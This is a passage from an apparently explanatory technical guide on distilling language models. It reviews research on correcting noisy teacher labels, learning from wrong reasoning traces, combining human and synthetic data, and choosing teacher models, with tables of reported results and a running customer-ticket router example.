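Here x is the ticket, and the sum runs over the possible labels y. Entropy is zero if one label gets all the probability. With natural logarithms and four teams, its maximum is 1.39, reached when each team gets 25 percent. The entropy is 0.88 if the teacher assigns the teams 55, 40, 3 and 2 percent, and 0.17 if it assigns them 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent.

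Lu and Smith ranked their 7B teacher's labels by entropy and replaced the most uncertain 5 or 25 percent with gold labels. They call this filtering, although they don't remove any examples from the training set. For 5,000 examples, this method requires 250 or 1,250 human labels.

They also tried prompting the teacher several times for each text, with different worked examples in the prompt. Where the answers disagreed, they used a human label instead. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy over five runs:

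| Dataset | Teacher's labels (%) | Human labels where entropy is high (%) | Human labels where answers disagree (%) | All gold labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Products | 92.7 | 91.8 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Manifestos | 71.5 | 71.1 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Tweets | 83.9 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 91.1 |

Relabelling the disagreements closed between 57 and 84 percent of the gap to gold labels. It also made the manifesto classifier much more stable. The share of sentences with the same prediction in all five runs rose from 30 to 82 percent, about the same as with gold labels. (The paper's summary says that neither method stabilises training, which doesn't fit this result.)

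Using entropy lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets. Correct labels are very unlikely to have made the training data worse, and most of the drops are within normal variation between runs, so the method probably had little effect. It may have helped with rare classes, since macro-F1 on the tweets rose from 56.5 to 61.4.

Entropy measures how uncertain the teacher is, so it doesn't flag errors the teacher makes with high confidence. If the teacher wrongly labels every invoice-download ticket "billing" with 97 percent probability, those tickets will be near the bottom of the list. Lu and Smith also point out that many language models are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often they are right. Changing the examples in the prompt tests whether the label depends on the particular prompt the company used, but it still misses errors the teacher makes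 under every prompt.

The better method is also more expensive. Running five prompts on each of the router's 8,000 training tickets would take 40,000 teacher calls. If the answers disagreed on 15 percent of the tickets, staff would have to label 1,200 tickets, which would take ten hours at 30 seconds each. Lu and Smith don't say how many labels they replaced, and they didn't compare the method with replacing the same number at random, so some of the gain may come from the amount of human labelling rather than the choice of examples.

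They also suggest an approach that they didn't test. People would check a small sample of labels, and a simple regression fitted to that sample would predict from a text's content whether the teacher is likely to mislabel it. Unlike entropy, this could find errors the teacher makes confidently.

### Checking final answers

For maths and programming, software can often check the teacher's answers so that wrong ones can be removed. Removing them made little difference in an early test, reported in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024). The test used Spider, a dataset in which the model turns a question into a database query, with Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher and Llama 2 7B as the student.

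Chan and colleagues found no significant gain from verifying the training data. They first compared verified and unverified sets of the same size. They also generated up to 100,000 examples and dropped the wrong ones, which left the verified set smaller. Adding data had a much larger effect. With 1,000 questions, increasing the number of unverified answers from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the student's accuracy from 45.6 to 63.3 percent.

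Chan and colleagues suggest that a weak student can still learn from a strong teacher's mistakes, such as a query that chooses the right tables and columns but gets one condition wrong. Verification also removed every example for the 10 percent of questions that the teacher couldn't answer, which made the data less varied. Both models are now old. The student began at only 23.7 percent, so it had plenty to learn even from faulty queries.

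Newer students show the same pattern with long reasoning traces. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B separately on Qwen3-8B's maths solutions with correct final answers and on those with wrong ones. After 16 epochs on 400 traces, the student trained on wrong answers averaged 34.2 percent across the two AIME years and GPQA, compared with 31.6 percent for the student trained on correct answers. On GPQA, the student trained on wrong answers scored 29.3 percent and the other 23.4 percent, while the differences on the AIME were small and went in both directions.

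Kopiczko and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. The wrong traces came from problems that the teacher failed to solve, so those problems were probably harder. If students learn more from hard problems, this benefit could hide the damage done by wrong answers.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger test that reduces this problem. They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. On five maths tests, students trained only on the wrong traces reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of students trained only on the correct ones. The gap was also small on tests of general knowledge, science and coding, which this table averages:

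| Student | Before training (%) | Correct traces (%) | Wrong traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

Although both groups come from the same 3,000 problems, the correct traces tend to come from easier ones, because a problem that the teacher solves 15 times out of 16 adds 15 correct traces and only one wrong one. But Yu and colleagues also found that larger students trained only on problems they could already solve improved about as much as students trained on a random set, which suggests that difficulty isn't very important here.

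### Why wrong solutions can help and wrong labels can't

The SFT loss covers every token of an answer. Yu and colleagues' traces averaged 1,337 tokens, so if a trace of that length goes wrong only in its last 20 tokens, more than 98 percent of it is still sound. Even when the error comes earlier, the student can still learn to break a problem into parts, carry a result from one step to the next and finish with an answer.

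Yu and colleagues tested their student models on the training problems to check whether they had simply memorised the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B solved 13.1 percent of these problems before training, 34.6 percent after training only on wrong solutions, and 36.4 percent after training on correct ones. It seems to have learned how to work through the problems without memorising the wrong answers.

Rejected solutions can therefore be worth keeping when correct ones are scarce. Adding five wrong traces for each of 512 correct ones raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on the maths tests from 20.4 to 26.4 percent. That student also trained for six times as many steps, which may explain part of the gain. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

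*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) also reports that students trained on unfiltered traces did better than those trained only on correct ones. It cites earlier work in which shuffling or deleting the steps of a solution did more damage than leaving in wrong final answers. It also cites a conflicting result from Lippmann and Yang (2025), who found that traces with wrong answers improved students, but less than traces with correct answers did.

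None of this applies to the ticket router, because a wrong one-word label contains no correct steps to learn from. A company training a model to write long solutions can probably spend less on checking them, but a company training a classifier should still correct as many labels as it can afford.

### Adding a few human examples

A small amount of human data can improve a student considerably. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) tested this on eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 was given each text and wrote the claim or question as well as its answer. The student was Llama 3 8B, trained with LoRA.

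Ashok and May kept the size of the training set fixed and gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones. Scores fell only slightly until 90 percent of the examples were synthetic, and then dropped considerably. In the next test, where most training sets had 5,000 examples, replacing just 125 synthetic examples with human ones improved results on every dataset. The pattern was the same with GPT-4 as the teacher and with Mistral 7B as the student.

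They then estimated how many synthetic examples a human one is worth. For each dataset, they trained on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve:

y = a₀ + a₁ log x

Here y is the score and x is the number of synthetic examples. They added 200 human examples, measured the new score, and used the curve to estimate how much synthetic data would have achieved the same score. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it would have taken more than 17,000 additional synthetic examples. Human examples would then be the cheaper choice unless each cost more than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. The paper gives a ratio of 73, in a sentence that swaps the two prices.

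On a dataset of questions about fairy tales, the same method gives 200,000 synthetic examples, but that figure is extrapolated much too far to rely on. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally. They think human data may provide something that no amount of synthetic data can replace.

It isn't clear whether the human examples helped by correcting the teacher's errors or by making the student's training data more like the test, whose questions were also written by people. GPT-3.5's questions were longer than the human ones and copied more wording from the text. They also drew on more of the text, while people tended to ask about its beginning. If a router is trained on real tickets, its training text already resembles what it will have to sort, so 125 human labels might help it less.

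### Synthetic data first, human data last

A company with both human and model-written data also has to decide how to combine them. Liu and colleagues compared training on a mixture of the two with training in two stages. They had about 1,000 human examples for each of three tasks: translating between Assamese and English, summarising conversations, and answering school science questions. A 70B teacher model generated both the questions and the answers for another 100,000 examples per task.

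In the two-stage method, the student first trained on the synthetic answers by SFT. It then learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the human examples alone. The measures in the table are COMET, a score for translation quality, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary, and accuracy:

| Task | 1B, mixed | 1B, two-stage | 3B, mixed | 3B, two-stage | 8B, mixed | 8B, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
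| Translation (COMET) | 78.1 | 78.7 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 40.5 | 42.8 | 42.2 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 |
| Science (accuracy) | 70.2 | 70.3 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 85.4 | 85.7 |

The two-stage students scored higher in all nine comparisons, but by only 0.1 to 2.4 points. The science test had 672 questions, so the largest difference there was about two questions. The two methods also used different losses on the synthetic examples, so the training order may not explain the whole difference. Adding the synthetic data had a much larger effect than training in two stages. Even mixing it in raised the 1B student's translation score from 69.9 to 78.1.

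There is a theoretical reason to expect the order of human and synthetic data to matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studies a learner that fits a linear rule and sees each example once. The human and synthetic examples have the same kinds of input, but the synthetic labels come from a teacher that follows a slightly different rule.

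In the simplest case, the true answer is θx and the teacher's answer is (θ + δ)x, plus some random noise. If a share p of a mixed dataset comes from the teacher, the learner converges to θ + pδ. Its squared error then has a floor proportional to p²δ², and adding more data in the same proportions doesn't lower it. If the learner instead trains on the teacher's labels first and human examples second, it starts the second stage near θ + δ, and each human example moves it closer to θ. If each example removes 1 percent of the remaining difference, 28 percent of the teacher's bias is left after 125 human examples and less than 1 percent after 500.

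Starting on synthetic data doesn't always help, even in this order. In the one-dimensional case, Li and Zou show that it beats training on the human data alone exactly when

δ² + σ²/M < (w₀ − θ)²

where w₀ is the learner's starting point, M is the number of synthetic examples and σ² is the variance of the noise in their labels. In other words, the synthetic stage has to bring the learner closer to the truth than it was at the start. If the learner starts 2 away from the truth, the teacher is off by 1 and the noise variance is 30, more than 10 synthetic examples are enough. If the teacher is off by 2 or more, no amount will help.

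This theory predicts a much bigger effect than Liu and colleagues found. With 100,000 synthetic examples and 1,000 human ones, p² is 0.98, so mixing should leave nearly all of the teacher's bias in place. The teacher's bias probably wasn't what limited these students' scores, since on the science questions, for example, the teacher scored 91 percent and the students only 70 to 86.

Training order could matter more for the router, where the student is likely to match the teacher and copy its mistakes. Suppose the data includes 100 invoice-download tickets, and staff have labelled ten of them. If the company mixes the two sets of labels, the teacher's 90 "billing" labels outweigh the ten "technical" ones. If it trains on the human labels last and on their own, the student sees no conflicting labels at that stage, although ten examples may be too few to change what it has learned. Nobody seems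 to have tested this directly with a teacher's systematic errors.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Noise-tolerant training leaves the labels alone and changes how much each one counts. The recent method by Merdjanovska and colleagues, who trained students to find names in text, multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

N is the number of tokens, ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on token i, and wᵢ is a weight of 1 or 0. The weight is 1 if the student's current prediction matches the teacher's label, or if it differs but the student's confidence in it is above a threshold. Otherwise the weight is 0, and the label drops out of the loss. Keeping labels that the student confidently disagrees with may seem backwards, since confident disagreement looks like better evidence that a label is wrong.

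The software sets the threshold without gold labels. It fits two overlapping curves to the student's confidence scores, treats one as the clean labels and the other as the noisy ones, and picks the score at which a token is equally likely to belong to either. It repeats this several times during training.

A single threshold for all tokens works badly because most words in a text aren't names. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore wrote separate versions for different errors. One drops only suspect "not a name" labels, which may be names that the teacher missed. Another drops only suspect name labels, where the teacher may have invented a name or given it the wrong type. These are the average F1 scores for DistilBERT, with three sets of teacher labels per dataset:

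| Dataset | Ordinary loss | One threshold for all | Missed names only | Name labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (medical) | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes (mixed sources) | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

The best version for each dataset improved on the ordinary loss by 0.8 to 2.0 points. (On Wikigold, a narrower version that targets invented names did slightly better than those in the table.) But one version, which drops suspect name labels, lowered the score on OntoNotes by 2.1 points. Using both versions together also lowered the score on every dataset, apparently because it removed too much of the training data.

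In 9 of the 12 sets of labels, the best version targeted the teacher's most common type of error. A company can't know which type is most common without checking some labels by hand. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the version for missed names when no type is clearly the most common.

These gains are small compared with the 9 to 17 points that separated the teacher's labels from clean ones. In a test where the wrong labels were known and all removed, the student did almost as well as with clean data. The errors are hard to find because once the student has learned one of the teacher's systematic mistakes, its prediction matches the wrong label, and the label keeps its full weight.

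Changing the loss function is a simpler option. The ordinary loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the student gives it. Yu and colleagues also tried −p. The gradient of the ordinary loss is 1/p times as large as that of −p, or 50 times as large when p is 0.02. Labels to which the student gives a very low probability therefore have little influence under −p. This loss also meets Ghosh and colleagues' condition for a symmetric loss, because its values over all possible labels always add up to −1.

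The drawback is that correct but difficult tokens also look unlikely to the student. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, −p worked better than the ordinary loss on simple solutions averaging 426 tokens, but much worse on traces averaging 9,062 tokens. Those long traces contain many changes of direction, which are hard to predict but important to learn. After training on them with −p, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote answers of more than 20,000 tokens on average, compared with about 14,000 and 13,000 with the ordinary loss. Yu and colleagues didn't tune the training settings separately for each loss, which could explain part of the difference. For a classifier, −p may make the student slower to learn rare classes.

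### Can LoRA resist wrong labels?

LoRA changes a model less freely than full fine-tuning, so it may leave less room to memorise errors. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives a formal version of this argument. If the original matrix has d rows and k columns, a LoRA update of rank r has

r(d + k − r)

numbers that can vary independently. When there are more training examples than this, some combinations of labels are impossible to fit exactly. The common patterns take little capacity, so the student can still learn those, while each stray error needs some capacity of its own.

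For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, a rank of 16 gives 32,512 free parameters, and developers usually add LoRA to many matrices at once. The router has only 8,000 training tickets, so the theorem's limit would be too high to prevent it from memorising every label.

Steele tested the idea with DistilBERT on news articles, replacing up to 60 percent of the labels at random. With LoRA ranks of 2 and 4, the model couldn't fit all the wrong labels even after 50 epochs. With ranks of 32 and 64, it came close to fitting every label when 40 percent were wrong. The best rank at 30 percent noise was about 8. A company worried about random errors should therefore use LoRA with a low rank.

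Steele didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) studies LoRA and similar methods under label noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* gives the error rates in that study as 20 to 60 percent. Kim, Kim and Lee found that these methods memorise fewer wrong labels, but that the noise also interferes more with learning from the correct ones. Both effects come from the methods' limited capacity. To address this, they send mostly examples that look clean through the added parameters and let the rest bypass them.

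Steele's most practical result is a way to find labelling errors by training two LoRA students, one with a rank of 4 and one with a rank of 16. If the rank-16 student fits a label much better than the rank-4 student does, the label is probably an error that the rank-16 student has memorised. With 30 percent random noise, this method found about 91 percent of the mislabelled news articles, and about 91 percent of the articles it flagged were mislabelled. The final classifier's accuracy was 91.5 percent with or without the method, but the method could give the company's staff a list of tickets to check.

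That list would probably not include the invoice-download tickets. "Send these to billing" is a simple rule, so both students would learn it and fit the wrong labels equally well. Steele tested only random errors.

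## Whether a stronger teacher makes a better student

A company could avoid some of these repairs by choosing a teacher that makes fewer mistakes. For one-word labels, a more accurate teacher should usually produce a better student, because the labels are all the student gets from the teacher. A student trained on long answers also picks up the teacher's way of writing and reasoning, and in several experiments a stronger teacher has produced a worse student.

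### Twenty teachers

The best-known test comes from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 19 teachers answer the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. A smaller comparison included a twentieth teacher, GPT-4.

They scored the students on 1,305 user requests from two public tests. For each request, a GPT model compared the student's answer with one from a version of GPT-4 and chose the better one. The score is the percentage of comparisons the student won, averaged over the two tests. This table averages it again over the five students:

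| Teacher family | Students' average score, by size of teacher |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 3.8B: 4.9; 7B: 5.1; 14B: 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 9.3; 9B: 11.4; 27B: 10.5 |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 5.1; 70B: 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 5.3; 70B: 6.6; 405B: 6.5 |
| Qwen2 | 1.5B: 1.6; 7B: 6.6; 72B: 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 9.0; 7B: 9.7; 14B: 9.0; 32B: 9.2; 72B: 12.2 |

In four of the six families, the largest teacher was not the best. All five students did worse with Qwen2-72B than with Qwen2-7B, and among the Phi-3 teachers, all five did worst with the largest. Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox.

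Not every case of a larger teacher doing worse is convincing. One student scored between 12.5 and 13.4 when trained on four different samples of 80,000 instructions, so the difference between the 70B and 405B Llama teachers could easily be due to chance. The best teacher overall, Qwen2.5-72B, was also the largest in its family. With an 8B student, the 27B Gemma teacher did slightly better than the 9B one, although the 405B Llama still did worse than the 70B.

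Two students, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, learned best from their own instruction-tuned versions. This has little practical use, since a company could start from the instruction-tuned version, but it suggests that students learn more easily from familiar answers.

### The compatibility score

Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for ranking teachers without training any students. They call it the compatibility-adjusted reward:

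CAR = r / (1 + βL)

Here r is the average quality of the teacher's answers, as scored by a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer). L is the untrained student's average loss on those answers, which is high when the student assigns them low probability. The constant β, which is set to 3, controls how much a high loss lowers the teacher's score. Suppose one teacher's answers have a quality of 20 and a loss of 0.5, and another's have a quality of 24 and a loss of 0.8. The first teacher scores 20/2.5 = 8.0 and the second 24/3.4 = 7.1, so the first ranks higher even though its answers are of lower quality.

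They compared the formula's ranking of the teachers with the ranking by students' actual scores, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. The correlation averaged 0.889 for the formula and 0.871 for the reward model alone, so nearly all of the formula's predictive power came from answer quality. With a weaker reward model, adding the student's loss slightly lowered the average, from 0.804 to 0.798. These results are weak evidence that compatibility explains the paradox.

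### Style and length

These tests may reward style. GPT-4 was the worst teacher in its comparison. The same 4B student scored 5.7 with GPT-4 as its teacher, 14.9 with Gemma 2 9B and 16.2 with Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4 probably didn't give worse answers than a 9B model. Xu and colleagues suggest that its answers were shorter and that the GPT judge scored longer ones higher.

Length probably doesn't fully explain the result. One of the two tests adjusts its win rate for length, and GPT-4's student still came last on it, with 6.6 percent against 16.1 percent for Gemma 2 9B's student. But the adjustment doesn't account for other aspects of style, such as headings and lists, and neither test checks answers against known correct answers.

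Another of their experiments also suggests that style matters a great deal. They had Gemma 2 9B answer each instruction five times and trained the 4B student on either the best or the worst of the five, as judged by a reward model. The student scored 13.9 with the best answers and 12.0 with the worst. With Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher, it scored only 7.1. The student did better with Gemma's worst answers than with a much larger model's ordinary ones, and a difference in style explains this more easily than a difference in correctness.

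### A retest on maths problems

If style were the only cause, the paradox should disappear on tests with checkable answers, but it doesn't. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 newer teachers write long reasoning traces for 5,000 maths problems. They trained five base models on each teacher's traces and repeated the process with three sets of traces per teacher. The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests for the four students of up to 8 billion parameters:

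| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 26.4 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 |
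| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 24.4 | 48.4 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 33.0 | 56.4 | 48.3 | 23.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 18.2 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 14.5 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 22.8 |

Every student scored 6 to 9 points higher with Qwen3-4B-Thinking as its teacher than with the 235B version. Every student also did better with the 20B GPT-OSS model as its teacher than with the 120B one. A judge's preferences can't explain these results, because the students' scores depended on getting the right final answer.

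A teacher's own score was a poor predictor of how well its students scored. Magistral-Small had the lowest score of the 11 teachers, yet its students scored higher than those of both GPT-OSS models. Teacher strength still mattered somewhat, since the three teachers that produced the best result for at least one of these students all scored above 82 percent themselves.

In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) found something similar in six languages other than English. They trained 240 students on answers from ten teachers and rated each teacher by a combination of its data quality and its students' performance. Neither a teacher's size nor its benchmark scores significantly predicted its rating, but only nine teachers had a known size, so the test could have missed a real effect. Within families, larger teachers did better. Gemma 3 was rated 0.47 at 4B, 0.60 at 12B and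 0.73 at 27B, while Llama 3.1 was rated −0.36 at 8B and 0.14 at 70B. The choice of family mattered more than size, since even Gemma 3 4B was rated higher than Llama 3.1 70B.

Miranda and colleagues suggest starting with a teacher from the student's own family if nothing else is known about the candidates. Such a teacher ranked first or second for three of the four base models they tried. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose larger models were weak teachers for nearly every student in these languages.

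### How surprising the answers should be

Xu and colleagues' formula treats any surprise as a drawback, but Yang and colleagues found that a moderate amount works best. Of the six teachers they list for Qwen2.5-7B, Magistral-Small wrote the least surprising traces, with an average loss of 0.55 per token, and GPT-OSS-20B wrote the most surprising, at 1.36. The best teacher, Qwen3-8B, was in between at 0.65. A student learns little from traces that closely match what it would have written, and has trouble learning from those too unlike its own writing.

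Their own measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, also looks at where each token stands among the student's predictions:

RSR = (average rank of the tokens) / (average surprisal of the tokens)

The ratio is a token's rank divided by its surprisal, and lower is better. The student's most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and so on. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the student gives the token, and is the same quantity as the loss. A token with a probability of 10 percent has a surprisal of 2.3, so its ratio is 0.9 if it's the student's second choice and 3.5 if it's the eighth. A token with a probability of 90 percent has a ratio of 9.5 because its surprisal is only about 0.1, which means the student can learn almost nothing from it. The ratio is therefore lowest for traces whose tokens are improbable for the student but still rank near the top of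 its choices.

Across the five students, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the scores after training. It needs only one pass of the untrained student over a sample of each teacher's traces, so narrowing down a list of teachers this way takes little compute. The evidence comes mainly from long maths traces and may not carry over to short labels.

### The learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that the student's size determines which teacher is best. They trained ten instruction-tuned students on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH and averaged their accuracy over five maths tests. In one comparison, the students learned either from long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, which include second thoughts and changes of approach, or from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the other, they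 learned from ordinary solutions by either a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, or a small one, Qwen2.5-3B.

In this table, a negative gap means that the short solutions or the small teacher worked better. (The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

| Student | Long traces (%) | Short traces (%) | Gap, long minus short | Gap, large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | −3.5 |
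| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | +4.3 |

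Every student of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, while every student of 7 billion or more did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B looks solid, since it scored 7 to 11 points lower with long traces on each of the three largest tests, but the difference for Llama-3.2-3B is too small to mean much.

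The evidence about large and small teachers is weaker. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so one problem can move a student's average by more than half a point. Most of the 3.5-point gap for Qwen2.5-0.5B comes from five problems on one of those tests. With pairs of Gemma and Llama teachers, the gaps for students of up to 3 billion parameters ranged from −1.8 to +2.7 points.

The design may also have favoured small teachers. Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers in a pair had solved, which removed the harder problems that only the large teacher could solve. Their results therefore depend more on how a teacher explains its solutions than on which problems it can solve.

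### Is the student's size really the cause?

One rival explanation is that small students lack the knowledge they need to follow a long trace. Li and colleagues support this with their finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in maths, had a much smaller gap than the general version of the same size. Size alone therefore can't explain the gap, although small models usually know less. Base models had larger gaps than instruction-tuned ones, which also suggests that earlier training matters.

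Training may also have been too short. Li and colleagues' students went through the data only twice, so the smaller ones may not have learned to finish their answers. In one of their examples, a student trained on long traces kept repeating its thoughts and failed to stop. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set of long traces could more than triple a student's score. Neither study trained a student of 3 billion parameters or fewer on long traces for many epochs, so this explanation is still open.

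The third possible explanation is the limit on output length, about 16,000 tokens. After training on long traces, Qwen2.5-3B wrote answers of 3,385 tokens on average, compared with 576 after training on short ones. Most of its answers were therefore far below the limit, but some may have reached it. If the answers that finished averaged 2,000 tokens, about 10 percent of all answers must have reached the limit, which is easily enough to account for a 3-point gap. A higher limit would not help if these answers were stuck in loops. Li and colleagues don't report how many answers finished, which is the most useful figure for settling the question.

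The crossover between 3 and 7 billion parameters is therefore best read as a result for 2024 models trained for two epochs. A company in the same position can expect short solutions to work better for its smallest students. The crossover may well move with newer base models or longer training.

### Mixing long and short traces

Li and colleagues got better results by mixing the two kinds of solution, with one long trace for every four short ones:

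| Student | Long only (%) | Short only (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 35.1 |

After training on the mixture, Qwen2.5-3B gave answers averaging 1,249 tokens and sometimes tried an alternative approach without getting lost in it. Mixing answers from the large and small teachers in the same proportions worked about as well, with the two students scoring 45.8 and 34.7 percent.

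The gains over short solutions alone are 2.5 and 2.0 points. They may be slightly inflated, because Li and colleagues picked the proportion that gave Qwen2.5-3B the best average on the same five tests. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews later work that also found that students typically do best with an intermediate mixture. But it cites a study in which even a little long data sharply reduced small students' scores, so a one-to-four mixture is a reasonable starting point rather than a rule.

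### The capacity gap

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in pretraining. The students had 143 million parameters or more and learned from scratch by matching a teacher's probabilities on web text. As the teacher improved, the student improved up to a point and then got worse, which is known as the capacity gap.

Training on probabilities differs from training on text in what the student has to copy. With text, the loss for each token is −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote and q is the student's probability for it. With probabilities, the loss is

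−Σₐ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the teacher samples its text at a temperature of 1, the text loss averages out to the same value over many samples, so text is a noisy version of the same lesson. At a temperature of zero, which Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used by default, the student sees only the teacher's first choice at each step.

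Busbridge and colleagues describe the student's loss with this formula:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on ordinary text, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by training directly on the text. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

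The first term falls as the teacher improves. The rest of the formula measures the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's, which grows as the teacher improves because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to imitate. For example, if the teacher's loss improves from 2.6 to 2.4 and the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3, the student's loss improves from 2.8 to 2.7. If the teacher's loss then improves to 2.2 and the gap grows to 0.55, the student's loss rises to 2.75. These numbers are invented, but the fitted curves have the same shape. If the student is larger or trains on more text, the teacher can improve further before the student's loss starts to rise.

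Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time was as good as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose teachers had similar scores but produced very different students. The results probably differ because Busbridge and colleagues' teachers all had the same design and learned from the same kind of text, while Yang and colleagues' teachers came from different companies and wrote in different styles.

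*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found the capacity gap in pretraining. When students trained on a lot of text, teachers the same size as the student worked better than larger ones, and among large teachers, those with less training worked better.

None of this shows that the same curve applies to fine-tuning. A student already has most of its knowledge before fine-tuning, needs far less text than in pretraining, and usually trains only on the teacher's text, without its probabilities. In the Tulu 3 experiments, matching the probabilities of a more extensively trained 70B teacher raised an 8B student's average score by about 4 points. The capacity gap is mainly a concern for companies that pretrain their own small models.

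### When the stronger teacher wins

Some recent results clearly favour the stronger teacher. *ChartVerse* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a student model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both images and text, to answer questions about charts. The student averaged 62.5 percent after training on 600,000 examples from a 30B teacher, and 64.1 percent after training on only 100,000 examples from a 235B teacher. The 235B teacher's student also did better on six of the seven test scores. The 1.6-point difference in averages was as large as the gain the 30B teacher's student got from a further stage of reinforcement learning.

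Three conditions favoured a stronger teacher here. Both teachers came from the student's own family, so differences in style were probably small. The student was larger than those that struggled in Li and colleagues' tests. The larger teacher was also clearly better at the task, averaging 67.9 percent against 62.9. But some of the gain may come from selection, because Liu, Lin and colleagues describe the 100,000 examples as a high-quality subset and don't compare them with 100,000 equally good examples from the 30B teacher.

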